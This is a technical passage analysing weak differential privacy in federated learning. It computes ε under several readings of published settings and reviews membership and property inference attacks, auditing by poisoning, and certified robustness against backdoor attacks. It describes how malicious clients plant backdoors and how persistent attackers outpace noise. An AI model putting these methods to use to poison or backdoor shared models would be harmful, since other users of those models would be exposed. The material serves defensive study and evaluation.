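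The case for simple defences is stronger. With a defence in place, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings, even when 1% of clients were compromised. Clipping protected the model as well as far more elaborate rules that filter or reorder updates, and it took much less computation. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, clipping kept accuracy at 86.6%, the same as plain averaging, while Krum, which selects a single update per round, got 46.9%. For data poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each client may contribute was already highly effective.

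None of this involved noise. Against an attacker who wants to wreck the model and controls at most 1% of the clients, clipping seems to be enough, leaving little for noise to improve.

Backdoors are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a backdoor needs to change the model's answers on only a few inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues backdoored an undefended word predictor with a 50% attack success rate using 8 of 80,000 clients. That is 0.01%, the same fraction that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning. Sun and colleagues found that backdoors weaken below 1%, but they used a digit task where honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the images under attack. Honest clients' data provides no such correction for a phrase that hardly anyone else types, so a fraction that is safe for one task cannot be assumed safe for another.

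## How much privacy the small noise provides

Weak differential privacy does not specify an ε, but anyone can calculate one from the clipping bound, the noise level, the cohort size and the number of rounds in which a client takes part. In the setting that Sun and colleagues tested, ε for a single round is between 5.6 and about 840, depending on how one reads their description of the noise.

### Adding up the loss over rounds

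A client reveals something in each round it takes part in. Composition is the rule for adding up these privacy losses, and in its simplest form it sums the ε values. The 2023 draft of the NIST guidelines by Near and colleagues gives the example of ten analyses of the same data, each at ε = 0.1, for a total of at most ε = 1.

The simple sum usually overstates the loss. It assumes that the noise turns out as badly as it can in every round, whereas lucky draws in some rounds offset unlucky ones in others. For Gaussian noise there is a tighter method, which measures each round by a different quantity, ρ:

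ρ = 1 / (2z²)

Here z is the noise multiplier. The values of ρ add up over the rounds, and only the total needs converting to an ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

With z = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, one round has ρ = 0.005 and ε = 0.48. Summing ε and δ over 100 rounds gives ε = 48 and δ = 10⁻³. Summing ρ instead gives ρ = 0.5, which converts to ε = 5.3 at the original δ. The converted ε also depends on the choice of δ. In an example from the NIST draft, ρ = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 1.45 at δ = 0.01 and to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰.

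Random selection of clients can reduce the loss further, because someone who sees the new model does not know whether a particular client was in the cohort at all. If the server includes each client independently with probability q, a round that would cost a known participant ε costs only

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

When ε is small, this is close to q·ε, a large reduction. Random selection helps least when the noise is small, because ε is then large and the result is close to ε − ln(1/q), which is only a fixed amount below ε. Sun and colleagues drew 30 of 3,383 clients, so q was about 0.9%. At that rate, selection would reduce an ε of 5.6 to 1.2, but an ε of 54 only to 49.

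With enough noise, sampling users can lower ε by more than the extra rounds raise it. McMahan and colleagues trained their word predictor with z = 1. For a client known to have taken part, one round would give ε = 6.9 at δ = 10⁻⁹, yet the whole training run gave ε = 4.6 because each round drew fewer than 1% of the users.

This reduction applies only if the selection is random and stays secret. A consortium in which every hospital takes part in every round doesn't get it. Ponomareva and colleagues also warn that the calculation has to match how the software picks its data. They note that many papers have calculated ε as if each example had been drawn independently, when the code shuffled the data and split it into fixed-size batches. Whether shuffling protects privacy as well is an open question.

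The privacy loss per round depends on z, which in weak differential privacy is too small to keep that loss low. Naseri and colleagues attribute the weak version's lack of privacy to the failure to track the total loss, but that explanation is incomplete. Tracking lets the server stop when the budget runs out, but it doesn't change how much privacy is lost in each round.

### The ε of Sun and colleagues' setting

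Sun and colleagues clipped updates at S = 5 with n = 30 clients, so one client can change the average by at most 5/30, or 0.167. Their noise value, 0.025, may be a variance or a standard deviation, and it may apply to the average or, as Naseri and colleagues describe it, to each update. If it applies to each update, averaging over 30 clients divides the standard deviation by √30. The table gives the privacy loss ε of one participation under each of the four possible readings, at δ = 10⁻⁵, assuming that all clients have equal weight and that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one client.

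| Meaning of 0.025 | σ on the average | z | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, on the average | 0.025 | 0.15 | 22 | 54 |
| Variance, on the average | 0.158 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| Standard deviation, on each update | 0.0046 | 0.027 | 667 | 840 |
| Variance, on each update | 0.029 | 0.17 | 17 | 44 |

An ε of 5.6 would be respectable for one round and would make "weak" a misleading name, but it requires noise of 0.158 on every parameter. Even in a network with only 100,000 parameters, that noise would have a total length of 50, ten times that of the longest possible average update. Sun and colleagues saw little harm to the main task, which is more consistent with the smaller noise levels but doesn't rule out the larger one.

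The Spanish next-word model in Google's keyboard app has a published privacy guarantee of ρ = 0.81, which Ponomareva and colleagues give as ε = 8.9. It covers everything on a user's device over the whole of training. If the noise added to the average in Sun and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of 0.025, the ρ for one participation was 27 times the keyboard model's total. If 0.025 was the variance, the ρ for one participation was below that total and the ρ for two was above it.

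Clients usually take part more than once. In 300 rounds, the number Naseri and colleagues used, each of the 3,383 writers would take part 2.7 times on average, and one or two of them would probably take part ten times or more. Ten participations bring ε = 5.6 up to 22, and ε = 54 up to about 320. (These figures leave out any benefit from random selection, which applies only if the attacker doesn't know which rounds a writer took part in.)

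Two of the assumptions also favour the defence. Sun and colleagues actually weighted clients by their number of examples, so a client with twice the average amount of data could change the result twice as much, halving its z. If neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a client instead of adding or removing one, z halves for everyone. One participation then gives ε = 12 instead of 5.6, or about 150 instead of 54, with the same noise.

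Other experiments with small noise differ even more. The next table applies the same formula to them, treating the stated noise level as the standard deviation of the noise on the average.

| Experiment | S | σ | n | z | ε for one participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan and colleagues, word prediction | 15 | 0.003 | 5,000 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Sun and colleagues, EMNIST | 5 | 0.025 | 30 | 0.15 | 54 |
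| Naseri and colleagues, EMNIST | 5 | 0.025 | 24 | 0.12 | 75 |
| Naseri and colleagues, Sentiment140 | 15 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.067 | 180 |
| Naseri and colleagues, Reddit | 10 | 0.015 | 10 | 0.015 | 2,500 |
| Naseri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.012 | 10 | 0.012 | 3,900 |

The setting with the smallest σ in the table has the strongest guarantee because of its cohort of 5,000. Among the runs that Naseri and colleagues group as "weak DP", σ varies by a factor of 2.5 but ε varies by a factor of about 50, so σ alone does not show how weak a setting's privacy guarantee is.

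### Attacks on the trained models

ε sets an upper limit on what an attacker can learn from a model, and a real attacker may learn much less. Naseri and colleagues tested this using Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr's 2019 membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

Four clients held equal shares of the data. One of them, the attacker, wanted to know whether any of the other three held a certain record. In the passive version of the attack, the attacker only watches how the shared model changes from round to round. In the active version, it deliberately makes the model worse on that record and submits the result as its update. If another client holds the record, that client's next round of training quickly repairs the damage. There is no such sharp correction if nobody holds it, so the attacker bases its guess on whether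 one appears.

Naseri and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), Purchase100 (shopping records) and Texas100 (hospital discharge records). Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of the active attack, followed by the model's main-task accuracy.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Purchase100 | Texas100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% / 82% | 68% / 84% | 66% / 56% |
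| Clipping at 15 | 74% / 81% | 67% / 82% | 65% / 55% |
| Clipping at 15 + noise 0.006 | 71% / 76% | 65% / 74% | 61% / 50% |
| Local, ε = 8.6 | 55% / 68% | 54% / 65% | 58% / 48% |
| Central, ε = 5.8 | 52% / 69% | 55% / 70% | 52% / 45% |

Weak noise did little for privacy here. Compared with clipping alone, it lowered the attack's accuracy by 2 to 4 points and main-task accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Central differential privacy brought the attack's accuracy close to random guessing on all three datasets, but it lowered main-task accuracy by 11 to 14 points compared with no defence.

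The passive attack gave similar results. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 73% without a defence, 70% with weak noise and 58% with central privacy.

A malicious server is more dangerous than a malicious client, because it receives each update separately and can send one client a different model from the others. When the server isolated a client in this way, the active attack on CIFAR-100 reached 91%. Local differential privacy reduced this to 53%. Neither central nor weak differential privacy can help against this attacker, because the server sees the updates before it adds any noise.

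#### What noise these tests used

The weak-noise results do not test Sun and colleagues' setting. With S = 15, σ = 0.006 and four clients, the noise multiplier z is only 0.0016, roughly a hundredth of the 0.15 calculated above, and one round gives an ε of about 200,000. Unsurprisingly, this noise protected nobody, but a multiplier a hundred times larger might have done better.

The ε = 5.8 for central privacy is also doubtful. Naseri and colleagues list z = 0.8 for CIFAR-100, and the formula above gives ε = 6.8 for a single round at that multiplier. Exact formulas for Gaussian noise lower this to about 5.7, so only one round would stay within 5.8. If all four clients take part in every round, ten rounds would give an ε of about 27.

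A more basic problem is that the run must have used far less noise than its stated ε requires. For z = 0.8, the usual formula σ = zS/n gives a standard deviation of 3 on every parameter, which is 500 times the weak noise of 0.006. In a model with a million parameters, the noise would have a length of 3,000, compared with at most 15 for the average update. A model trained with that much noise could not have learned anything, but this one reached 69% accuracy.

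The measured accuracies are still valid for whatever noise the code added. They may even be useful to operators who can't use a small ε, since they would mean that far less noise than a formal guarantee requires can defeat this particular attack. But they can't show what ε = 5.8 achieves, so they aren't a sound basis for choosing a privacy budget.

An attack's average accuracy can also be close to 50% even when the leak is serious. Suppose an attacker identifies 4% of the records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 52%, the same as under central privacy on CIFAR-100, although one person in 25 has no protection. An operator would want to know the attack's accuracy on the most exposed records.

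#### Inferring a property of a client's data

Naseri and colleagues also tested property inference, in which the attacker tries to learn a general property of another client's data that is unrelated to the model's task. In their experiment, the model classified faces by gender, and the attacker tried to detect whether the target's photographs had a certain racial characteristic. The attacker computed updates from its own photographs with and without the characteristic, then trained a second classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart.

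The attack's scores are areas under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With five clients, the attack scored 0.97 without a defence, 0.95 with local privacy at ε = 10.7 and 0.94 with central privacy at ε = 8.1. With 30 clients, it scored about 0.5 with or without a defence, so the protection came from averaging over more clients rather than from the noise.

The local result is expected, because record-level privacy hides single photographs and the attacker is looking for a pattern across many. Client-level privacy should in principle hide such patterns, but ε = 8.1 was too weak to do so here. At ε = 4.7, with five clients, the gender classifier was right only 59% of the time, which is too low to be useful. Naseri and colleagues did not test weak noise against this attack because they reasoned that it could not succeed where a stronger guarantee had failed.

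### What counts as a meaningful ε

According to the NIST draft by Near and colleagues, the current consensus is that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Ponomareva and colleagues put the same range in the top tier of their recommendations. Their second tier, "reasonable" guarantees, runs up to ε = 10, and above that they see little or no formal protection. They intend these tiers for guarantees that cover everything one user contributes, so a record-level ε of 8 doesn't qualify for the second tier if each user has hundreds of records.

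The disagreement is over values of ε above 1. The NIST draft notes that many deployments have used values up to 20, and that experiments at the upper end have not always found meaningful protection. The US Census Bureau, for example, used ε = 12.2 for a set of demonstration data. The draft allows that larger values may be useful in some situations, and treats the choice of ε as an open question.

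Ponomareva and colleagues call the limit of ε = 10 a widely used but undocumented goal. The main argument for it is that complex models still work well enough there, but good performance does not make the limit safe. Suppose an acquaintance thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person took part in training. Leaving δ aside, the guarantee allows the odds to grow by a factor of up to e^ε after the acquaintance studies the model. The 1% can rise to 2.7% at ε = 1 and to 99.6% at ε = 10.

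Ponomareva and colleagues defend such values by noting that the calculation assumes an attacker who sees the model after every step, whereas most operators release only the final one. They expect better accounting to show that the real protection is stronger. This argument is weaker in federated learning, because the server sends the current model to a new cohort in every round. A malicious client can keep each version it receives, and several colluding clients can collect most of the versions.

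#### Protection at very large ε

The evidence that large values of ε help is better for reconstruction attacks, which try to recover the training data itself. Ponomareva and colleagues collect several such results, all with record-level guarantees. Carlini and colleagues (2019) found that a language model memorised significantly less even at ε = 10⁹. In another language-model experiment, training at ε = 320 cut the success of attempts to extract training text by a factor of 15. Balle and colleagues (2022) found that ε between 100 and 10,000 made a reconstruction attack much less effective with almost no loss of accuracy.

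Under differential privacy, if an attacker could guess a secret with probability p without the client's data, seeing the model raises that probability to at most e^ε · p + δ. For a random 30-digit number, p is 10⁻³⁰. Even with ε = 54, e^ε · p is only about 3 in 10 million, so with δ = 10⁻⁵ the attacker's chance is at most about 1 in 100,000. For a yes-or-no question such as membership in the training data, p is one half, so at ε = 54 the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't limit the attacker.

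The same noise can therefore protect a long secret and leave membership exposed. But the guarantee for long secrets weakens as the client takes part more often. After ten participations at this noise level, ε is about 320 and the bound no longer rules out recovery of the 30-digit number. Most real secrets are also easier to guess than random digits, because sentences follow grammar and faces resemble other faces, and an attacker may be satisfied with an approximate copy. In such cases, a low success rate in experiments is due partly to the noise and partly to the limits of the attack.

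Sceptics reply that other methods might protect privacy just as well. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2022), cited by Ponomareva and colleagues, found that in some cases a large ε protected no better than ordinary techniques against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues call such guarantees "DP in the name only". It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the noise and how much from clipping. Cummings and colleagues (2023) argue that clipping alone can blunt many membership attacks. Naseri and colleagues saw almost no such benefit in their tests, but their clipping bound of 15 may have been too loose to show one.

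Ponomareva and colleagues answer that even a large ε lets an operator quantify improvements and limits future attacks. When ε is above 10, they want further evidence before anyone releases a model, such as tests with real attacks or the removal of sensitive data before training. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data, keeps the same tiers but calls a guarantee above 10 "vacuous" on its own. It also acknowledges that operators currently cannot achieve lower values when they train large models on complex text or images.

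By these standards, on three of the four readings, Sun and colleagues' setting falls in the lowest tier after one participation. On the fourth, it starts in the second tier and drops out of it after three known participations, when ε reaches 10.4. A federated operator who wants to claim that small noise protects privacy would therefore need to rely mostly on measurement.

### Auditing by poisoning

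The membership attacks above are a poor way to measure ε. Any attack that succeeds proves that ε is at least a certain size, because a procedure with a smaller ε would have made that success impossible. If the attack flags a share TPR of the cases where the record was present and a share FPR of those where it was absent, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

On CIFAR-100 without a defence, the active attack was right 75% of the time. If it made both kinds of mistake equally often, this proves only that ε is at least ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. The true ε of that model is infinite, because it was trained without noise. With weak noise the attack was right 71% of the time, which by the same calculation proves that ε is at least 0.9. The calculated bound for that setting was about 200,000 per round.

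The gap arises partly because ordinary records are easy to hide. A typical photograph of a dog changes the model in much the same way as thousands of others, but differential privacy has to hold for every possible record, including very strange ones. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea therefore used poisoned examples, crafted to change the model as detectably as possible. The auditor trains many models with the poison and many without it, then tests how reliably it can tell the two groups apart. This gives a tighter lower bound than ordinary membership inference.

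Auditors and attackers both use poisoning, but an attacker wants the model to misbehave, while an auditor only needs the poison to leave a recognisable trace. An audit measures how detectable one contribution can be in the model, so it may find a strong trace even when the model has no working backdoor.

Audits of this kind work poorly for the large values of ε that matter for weak noise. Suppose the auditor trains 500 models with the poison and 500 without, and the test classifies every one correctly. The true error rates could still be as high as about 0.6%, so the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 5.1. Demonstrating ε = 54 by counting errors would take more than 10²³ models. Later methods need far fewer models, and some need only one, which makes audits practical for large systems.

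How close an audit's estimate comes to the calculated ε depends mostly on what the auditor can see. Ponomareva and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues (2023) obtained tight estimates for Gaussian noise when the auditor saw the updates during training. When the auditor saw only the final model's predictions, or didn't know the details of the privacy mechanism, a large gap remained even with strong attacks. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest that an operator who releases only predictions might accept an ε in the second tier if the strongest known audit finds a value ten times smaller.

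A federated server can't rely on an audit of the finished model in the same way, because its clients see the model during training. The auditor would have to act as a client that keeps every version it receives. Even then, a low result only shows that this audit found little, and someone may later devise a stronger one.

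## What theory says noise does to a poisoning attack

Differential privacy in principle limits the effect of any attack that one client can make, whereas an audit or experiment covers only the attacks tested. The strength of this limit depends on ε and on how many clients attack together.

### From one record to a group

Take some property that a trained model may have, such as a working backdoor, and let P(D) be the probability that training on the dataset D produces a model with that property. Suppose that training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. If D₁ differs from D₀ in one record, P(D₁) is at most e^ε · P(D₀). Changing a second record gives D₂, and P(D₂) is at most e^ε · P(D₁), which is at most e^(2ε) · P(D₀). After k such steps,

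P(Dₖ) ≤ e^(kε) · P(D₀)

This property is called group privacy. A record here is whatever unit the guarantee covers, so a client-level guarantee extends to k clients in the same way.

If δ is above zero, it grows faster than ε as the number of clients increases. Each additional client multiplies the accumulated δ by e^ε and adds another δ, so k clients have a joint δ of δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ten clients have a joint ε of 10 and a joint δ of 0.13, which is a very weak guarantee. For Gaussian noise, a direct calculation gives a better one. Ten clients can move the average ten times as far as one, so z falls to a tenth and ρ rises a hundredfold. One round at z = 4.8 then gives ε = 1.0 for one client and ε = 12 for ten, with δ still at 10⁻⁵.

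### A lower bound on the attacker's cost

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to limit what poisoning can achieve. They give every model a cost C, which measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, the cost could be the share of the attacker's inputs on which the model does not give the attacker's output. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, but not the random noise that the algorithm will draw. They may change, add or delete up to k items, turning the dataset D into D̃, and they want the expected cost J(D̃) to be as low as possible. If training is ε-differentially private and the cost is never negative, then

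J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

The proof starts from the fact that the expected cost is the area under the curve that gives, for each value a, the probability that the cost exceeds a. Changing one item can shrink each probability by at most a factor of e^ε, so the area shrinks by at most the same factor. Repeating the argument k times gives the theorem.

Under a second version, a quantity that the attacker wants to increase can grow by at most a factor of e^(kε). Both versions apply to a backdoor's success rate, so its limit is the lower of the two. The table assumes that a model trained on clean data gives the output the attacker wants on 1% of the attacker's inputs by accident.

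| ε | k | Lowest possible cost, relative to clean training | Highest possible attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% | 99.996% |
| 54 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻²²% | practically 100% |

At ε = 1, the theorem allows one attacker to achieve very little but puts almost no limit on ten. The last row uses the ε calculated above for one participation in Sun and colleagues' setting, on one reading of their noise. The inequality still holds there, but it rules nothing out. This doesn't show that an attack will succeed, because the theorem only gives an upper limit on what an attack can achieve.

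Gaussian noise always has a δ above zero, which weakens the theorem further. When δ = 0, the attacker can never reduce the expected cost to zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the corresponding bound in Ma and colleagues no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker controls 13 items.

#### How close real attacks came

Ma and colleagues also built attacks on private versions of logistic regression and ridge regression, two simple linear methods. They used gradient descent to search for the most damaging changes to the training items. In one test, with 317 points in a plane and ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to push the model towards particular parameters. The attacker's cost was 3.43 after changing ten points and 1.20 after changing all 317. The theorem would allow an attacker who controls every point to reduce the cost by a factor of about 6 × 10¹³.

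Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The bound uses only the privacy property and ignores how the particular learner works, so analysing that learner might give a tighter bound. Their attacks may also not have been the best possible. The noise itself probably accounts for part of the gap in this test, because the attack was scored by squared distance from the target parameters, and an attacker who cannot predict the noise cannot remove the distance it adds.

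The attacks still worked when the attacker could poison enough data. In records of 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1, the attacker could get a small cluster of abnormal cases classified as normal. In a dataset of 1,598 wines, with ε = 1, poisoning 100 entries raised the predicted quality of a bad wine towards the top of the scale. Attacks also became more effective as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

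Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) extended the theorem to malicious clients in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. They found the bound generally tight when few clients attack or the attack is strong. The theorem is therefore informative when ε is small and there are few attackers, but under weak differential privacy ε is not small, and there is no reason to expect so few attackers.

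### A persistent attacker in a linear model

The theorem gives no useful limit at large ε, so we need a simpler calculation to see what small noise might do. Suppose the backdoor depends only on how far the model has moved in one direction, and the effects of successive rounds add up. One malicious client takes part in every round and always sends an update of length S in that direction. Averaging over n clients reduces each update to S/n, so after T rounds the client has moved the model by TS/n.

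The noise in each round has a standard deviation of σ in that direction, however many parameters the model has. Independent draws partly cancel, so after T rounds the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of only σ√T. The ratio of the attacker's push to the noise is

(TS/n) ÷ (σ√T) = √T · S/(σn) = √T / z

The attacker's total push grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the total noise grows only with the square root of that number, so attacking in more rounds helps the attacker. With c colluding clients in every one of T rounds, the ratio of push to noise is c√T/z, where z is the noise multiplier. The next table gives this ratio for a single attacker in Sun and colleagues' setting under three interpretations of their noise, and for the z that would keep the ratio at about 1 over 300 rounds.

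| z | 1 round | 100 rounds | 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | 37 | 370 | 630 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 67 | 115 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 11 | 18 |
| 17 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With S = 5 and 30 clients a round, z = 17 adds noise of nearly 3 to every parameter. That is more than 100 times the 0.025 in their paper, and no network would learn anything under that much noise.

An attacker who takes part in fewer rounds has a weaker push relative to the noise, because noise accumulates in every round but the attacker pushes only in some. If the attacker takes part in a fraction q of R rounds, the ratio of push to noise is q√R/z. At z = 0.15, an attacker selected in 1% of 300 rounds has a ratio of 1.2, compared with 115 for one selected in every round. Small noise could blur the effect of those three clipped updates, but they would not have moved the model far anyway.

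Adding noise to a push also doesn't remove it. The noise averages zero, so it is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder them. In the earlier example, with a cohort of 30 and S = 1, the attacker has to move the model by 2, which takes 60 rounds without noise. After 90 rounds the push adds up to 3, and the backdoor is almost certain to work with σ = 0.025 but works only about three times in four with σ = 0.16. After 30 rounds the push adds up to only 1. The attack then has practically no chance with σ = 0.025, but with σ = 0.16 the noise moves the model the rest of the way about one time in eight.

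#### The same ratio measures privacy

Suppose someone sees the model after every round and wants to know whether a certain client took part. In the linear model, the change in each round follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on 0 without the client and on S/n with it. The best test adds up the changes over all T rounds. The totals with and without the client follow bell curves whose centres are √T/z standard deviations apart.

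At a ratio of 1, the best test that makes both kinds of mistake equally often is wrong 31% of the time. At a ratio of 2 it is wrong 16% of the time, and at 6.7, the ratio for one round at z = 0.15, it is wrong only 0.04% of the time. The total privacy loss ρ = T/(2z²) is half the square of the ratio, so the Google keyboard model's published ρ of 0.81 corresponds to a ratio of 1.3.

In this model, privacy and robustness to a persistent client are therefore the same thing, so noise too small to hide a client's participation is also too small to mask its influence on training. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that the noise in weak differential privacy stops a persistent attacker.

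#### What the model leaves out

In practice, honest clients pull the model back. Suppose they undo a share a of the accumulated push in every round. The push then levels off at S/(an), and its ratio to the noise at about √(2/a)/z. With S = 5 and n = 30, the push levels off at 8.3 if honest clients undo 2% a round, and at 0.33 if they undo half. An attacker who needs to move the model by 2 would succeed in the first case and fail in the second, regardless of the noise. Clipping and honest training together can therefore stop a persistent attacker, which fits the earlier finding that a tighter clipping bound reduced the backdoor more than added noise did.

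Neural networks are also nonlinear. The update that plants a backdoor depends on the current model, so the attacker must retrain from a noisy starting point in each round. Noise also disturbs every other direction, which can damage internal features that the backdoor relies on.

Finally, noise hinders learning rare patterns more than common ones, because fewer clients reinforce a rare pattern. Rare patterns include backdoors known only to the attacker, but also unusual names and dialect words that only a few honest clients use. These effects may explain why small noise lowered attack success by several points in the federated experiments, although the linear model predicts almost no benefit. However, no theorem establishes how large these effects are.

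### Certificates from differential privacy

A certificate is a proof that the prediction for one test input would have been the same under any attack up to a stated size, including attacks not yet invented. Xie and colleagues derive certificates directly from the privacy guarantee.

Training with noise gives a slightly different model each time. Let F₁ be the model's confidence in its top class for the input, averaged over all the models that training might produce, and let F₂ be the average confidence in the runner-up. One malicious client can lower F₁ to no less than e^(−ε)(F₁ − δ) and raise F₂ to no more than e^ε · F₂ + δ. The top class is certain to stay ahead if

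F₁ > e^(2ε) · F₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

Group privacy extends this to several clients. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of malicious clients is below

K = (1/2ε) · ln[(F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

With ε = 0.63, δ = 0.0029 and average confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, K is 3.4, so the prediction is safe against three malicious clients. At ε = 1 and the same confidences, K is 2.2. A smaller ε would raise K if the confidences stayed the same, but the extra noise brings them closer together. If ε = 0.2 brought the confidences to 0.7 and 0.3, K would be only 2.1.

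Xie and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments. They trained a model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with 200 clients, 20 of them per round. The largest attack they could certify against was about four malicious clients, or 2%, at ε = 0.63. The model was 97% accurate without an attack, so little accuracy was lost on this very easy task. The largest certified attack occurred at an ε of about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and about 0.22 for classifying tweets. The certified number of attackers fell when the clients' data differed more.

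The privacy guarantee behind the digit result is weaker than ε = 0.63 suggests. With 200 clients, δ should be much smaller than 1/200, but it is 0.0029, which is more than half of that. Xie and colleagues also had to train 1,000 separate models to estimate the average confidences. They point out that every training run uses up privacy budget, so the simple sum for 1,000 runs is ε = 630. Releasing only one of the models would not solve this in federated learning, because the clients see each model as it trains. With this procedure, an operator therefore cannot have both a well-estimated certificate and the small ε.

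Small noise cannot produce such a certificate. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the last term of the condition exceeds 1 once ε passes 11.5, and confidence cannot exceed 1. On three of the four readings, Sun and colleagues' setting passes that limit after a single participation. On the fourth, ε is 5.6, and a certificate would require the runner-up's confidence to be below about 1 in 73,000.

The same formulas apply to record-level privacy, where K is the number of poisoned training examples rather than clients. For this case, Xie and colleagues must assume that attackers add the noise as instructed, and even an attacker who does so may hold far more examples than the certificate covers.

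### CRFL: a certificate without a privacy claim

Robustness can be certified without deriving the guarantee from ε. In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) do this using clipping and noise, and say that the noise can generally be smaller than a strong privacy guarantee would need.

Unlike weak differential privacy, CRFL clips the whole model rather than each update. The server averages the unclipped updates, scales down the model's parameters if their norm exceeds a limit, and adds Gaussian noise. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and combines their predictions on each input by vote. This takes only one training run.

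The certificate limits the size of the backdoor, meaning the length of the change that the attacker makes to each poisoned example. If c clients attack in the same way, the prediction cannot change as long as this length is below

r = σ · √(−ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)) / (c · L · a · √(2Q))

p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up, and L measures how much the training gradient changes when an example changes. The strength of each client's attack, a, is the product of the client's weight in the average, boost factor, number of local training steps, learning rate and poisoned share of data. Q is a number below 1 that shrinks as clean training continues after the attack.

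The certified size is thus proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the number of attackers and their boost. Boosting an update by a factor of 30 cuts the certified size to a thirtieth. Since CRFL never clips individual updates, an attacker with no limit on boosting can make the certificate worthless. Clipping each update first would prevent this.

In theory, Q falls to zero over enough rounds and the certified size becomes infinite. In the experiments, more rounds did not increase the largest certified size. Xie, Chen and colleagues attribute this to numerical issues, but the formula is enough to explain it. Each round multiplies Q by a factor that depends on the length limit divided by the noise. With a limit of 10 and noise of 0.01, that factor is so close to 1 that no feasible number of rounds would make a difference.

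The proof also assumes that all the attackers strike in one round and train honestly afterwards, so it does not cover a persistent attacker, against whom noise is least likely to work. Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest applying the analysis to each attack in turn, but did not test this. The proof requires a convex loss function, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and the experiments used logistic regression on digits, letters and loan records.

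Adding more noise during training extended the certified guarantee to larger backdoors but lowered accuracy, whereas the noisy voting at the end lowered it only slightly. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) later tested CRFL against a stronger attack called F3BA. Adding enough noise for the guarantee to cover the whole trigger stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy.

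### Tighter certificates

A single pair of ε and δ describes Gaussian noise rather crudely. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, use the whole privacy profile instead, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. If p₁ and p₂ are now the probabilities that a newly trained model picks the top class and the runner-up, the prediction is safe when

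max [e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε))] + max [e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε))] > 1

where each maximum is over all values of ε. The first term is the lowest that an attack can push p₁, and the second is the lowest that it can push 1 − p₂. Together they exceed 1 exactly when the top class stays ahead.

For plain Gaussian noise, this condition depends only on the ratio √T/z. If the top class has a probability of 99% and the runner-up 1%, the prediction is safe when the ratio is below 2.3. On the most favourable reading of Sun and colleagues' noise, z = 0.95, the condition certifies the prediction against a client that takes part in up to four rounds. The cruder condition required the runner-up's probability to be below 1 in 73,000 for a single round. At z = 0.15, one round gives a ratio of 6.7, so even the tighter method cannot certify the prediction.

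Saxena and colleagues applied the method to centralised training, where the attacker adds or removes training examples. They used a noise multiplier of 3 and random batches of about 128 out of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They observed that, at these settings, selecting each example with probability q has nearly the same effect as dividing the noise by q, which agrees with the ratio q√R/z above. Eight passes over the data take about 3,125 steps, which gives a ratio of 0.048 for one example. A prediction with probabilities of 99% and 1% would then not change if the attacker added or removed up to about 48 examples, or 0.1% of the data.

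This is a small attack, given that the noise is quite heavy. Saxena and colleagues started from a network already trained on other photographs to limit the loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that robustness guarantees can still make a model less useful. The certificates also weakened with more passes over the data, and estimating the probabilities again required training many models.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add noise to the data instead of the updates and make no privacy claim. They draw a small random sample of the training set, add noise to its images and train a model on them. They repeat this thousands of times and let the models vote on a test image, to which they also add noise. An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The method first calculates an upper limit on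 the divergence that an attack can cause between the randomised datasets. It then finds the worst vote shares for the top class within that limit, and certifies the prediction if the top class still leads.

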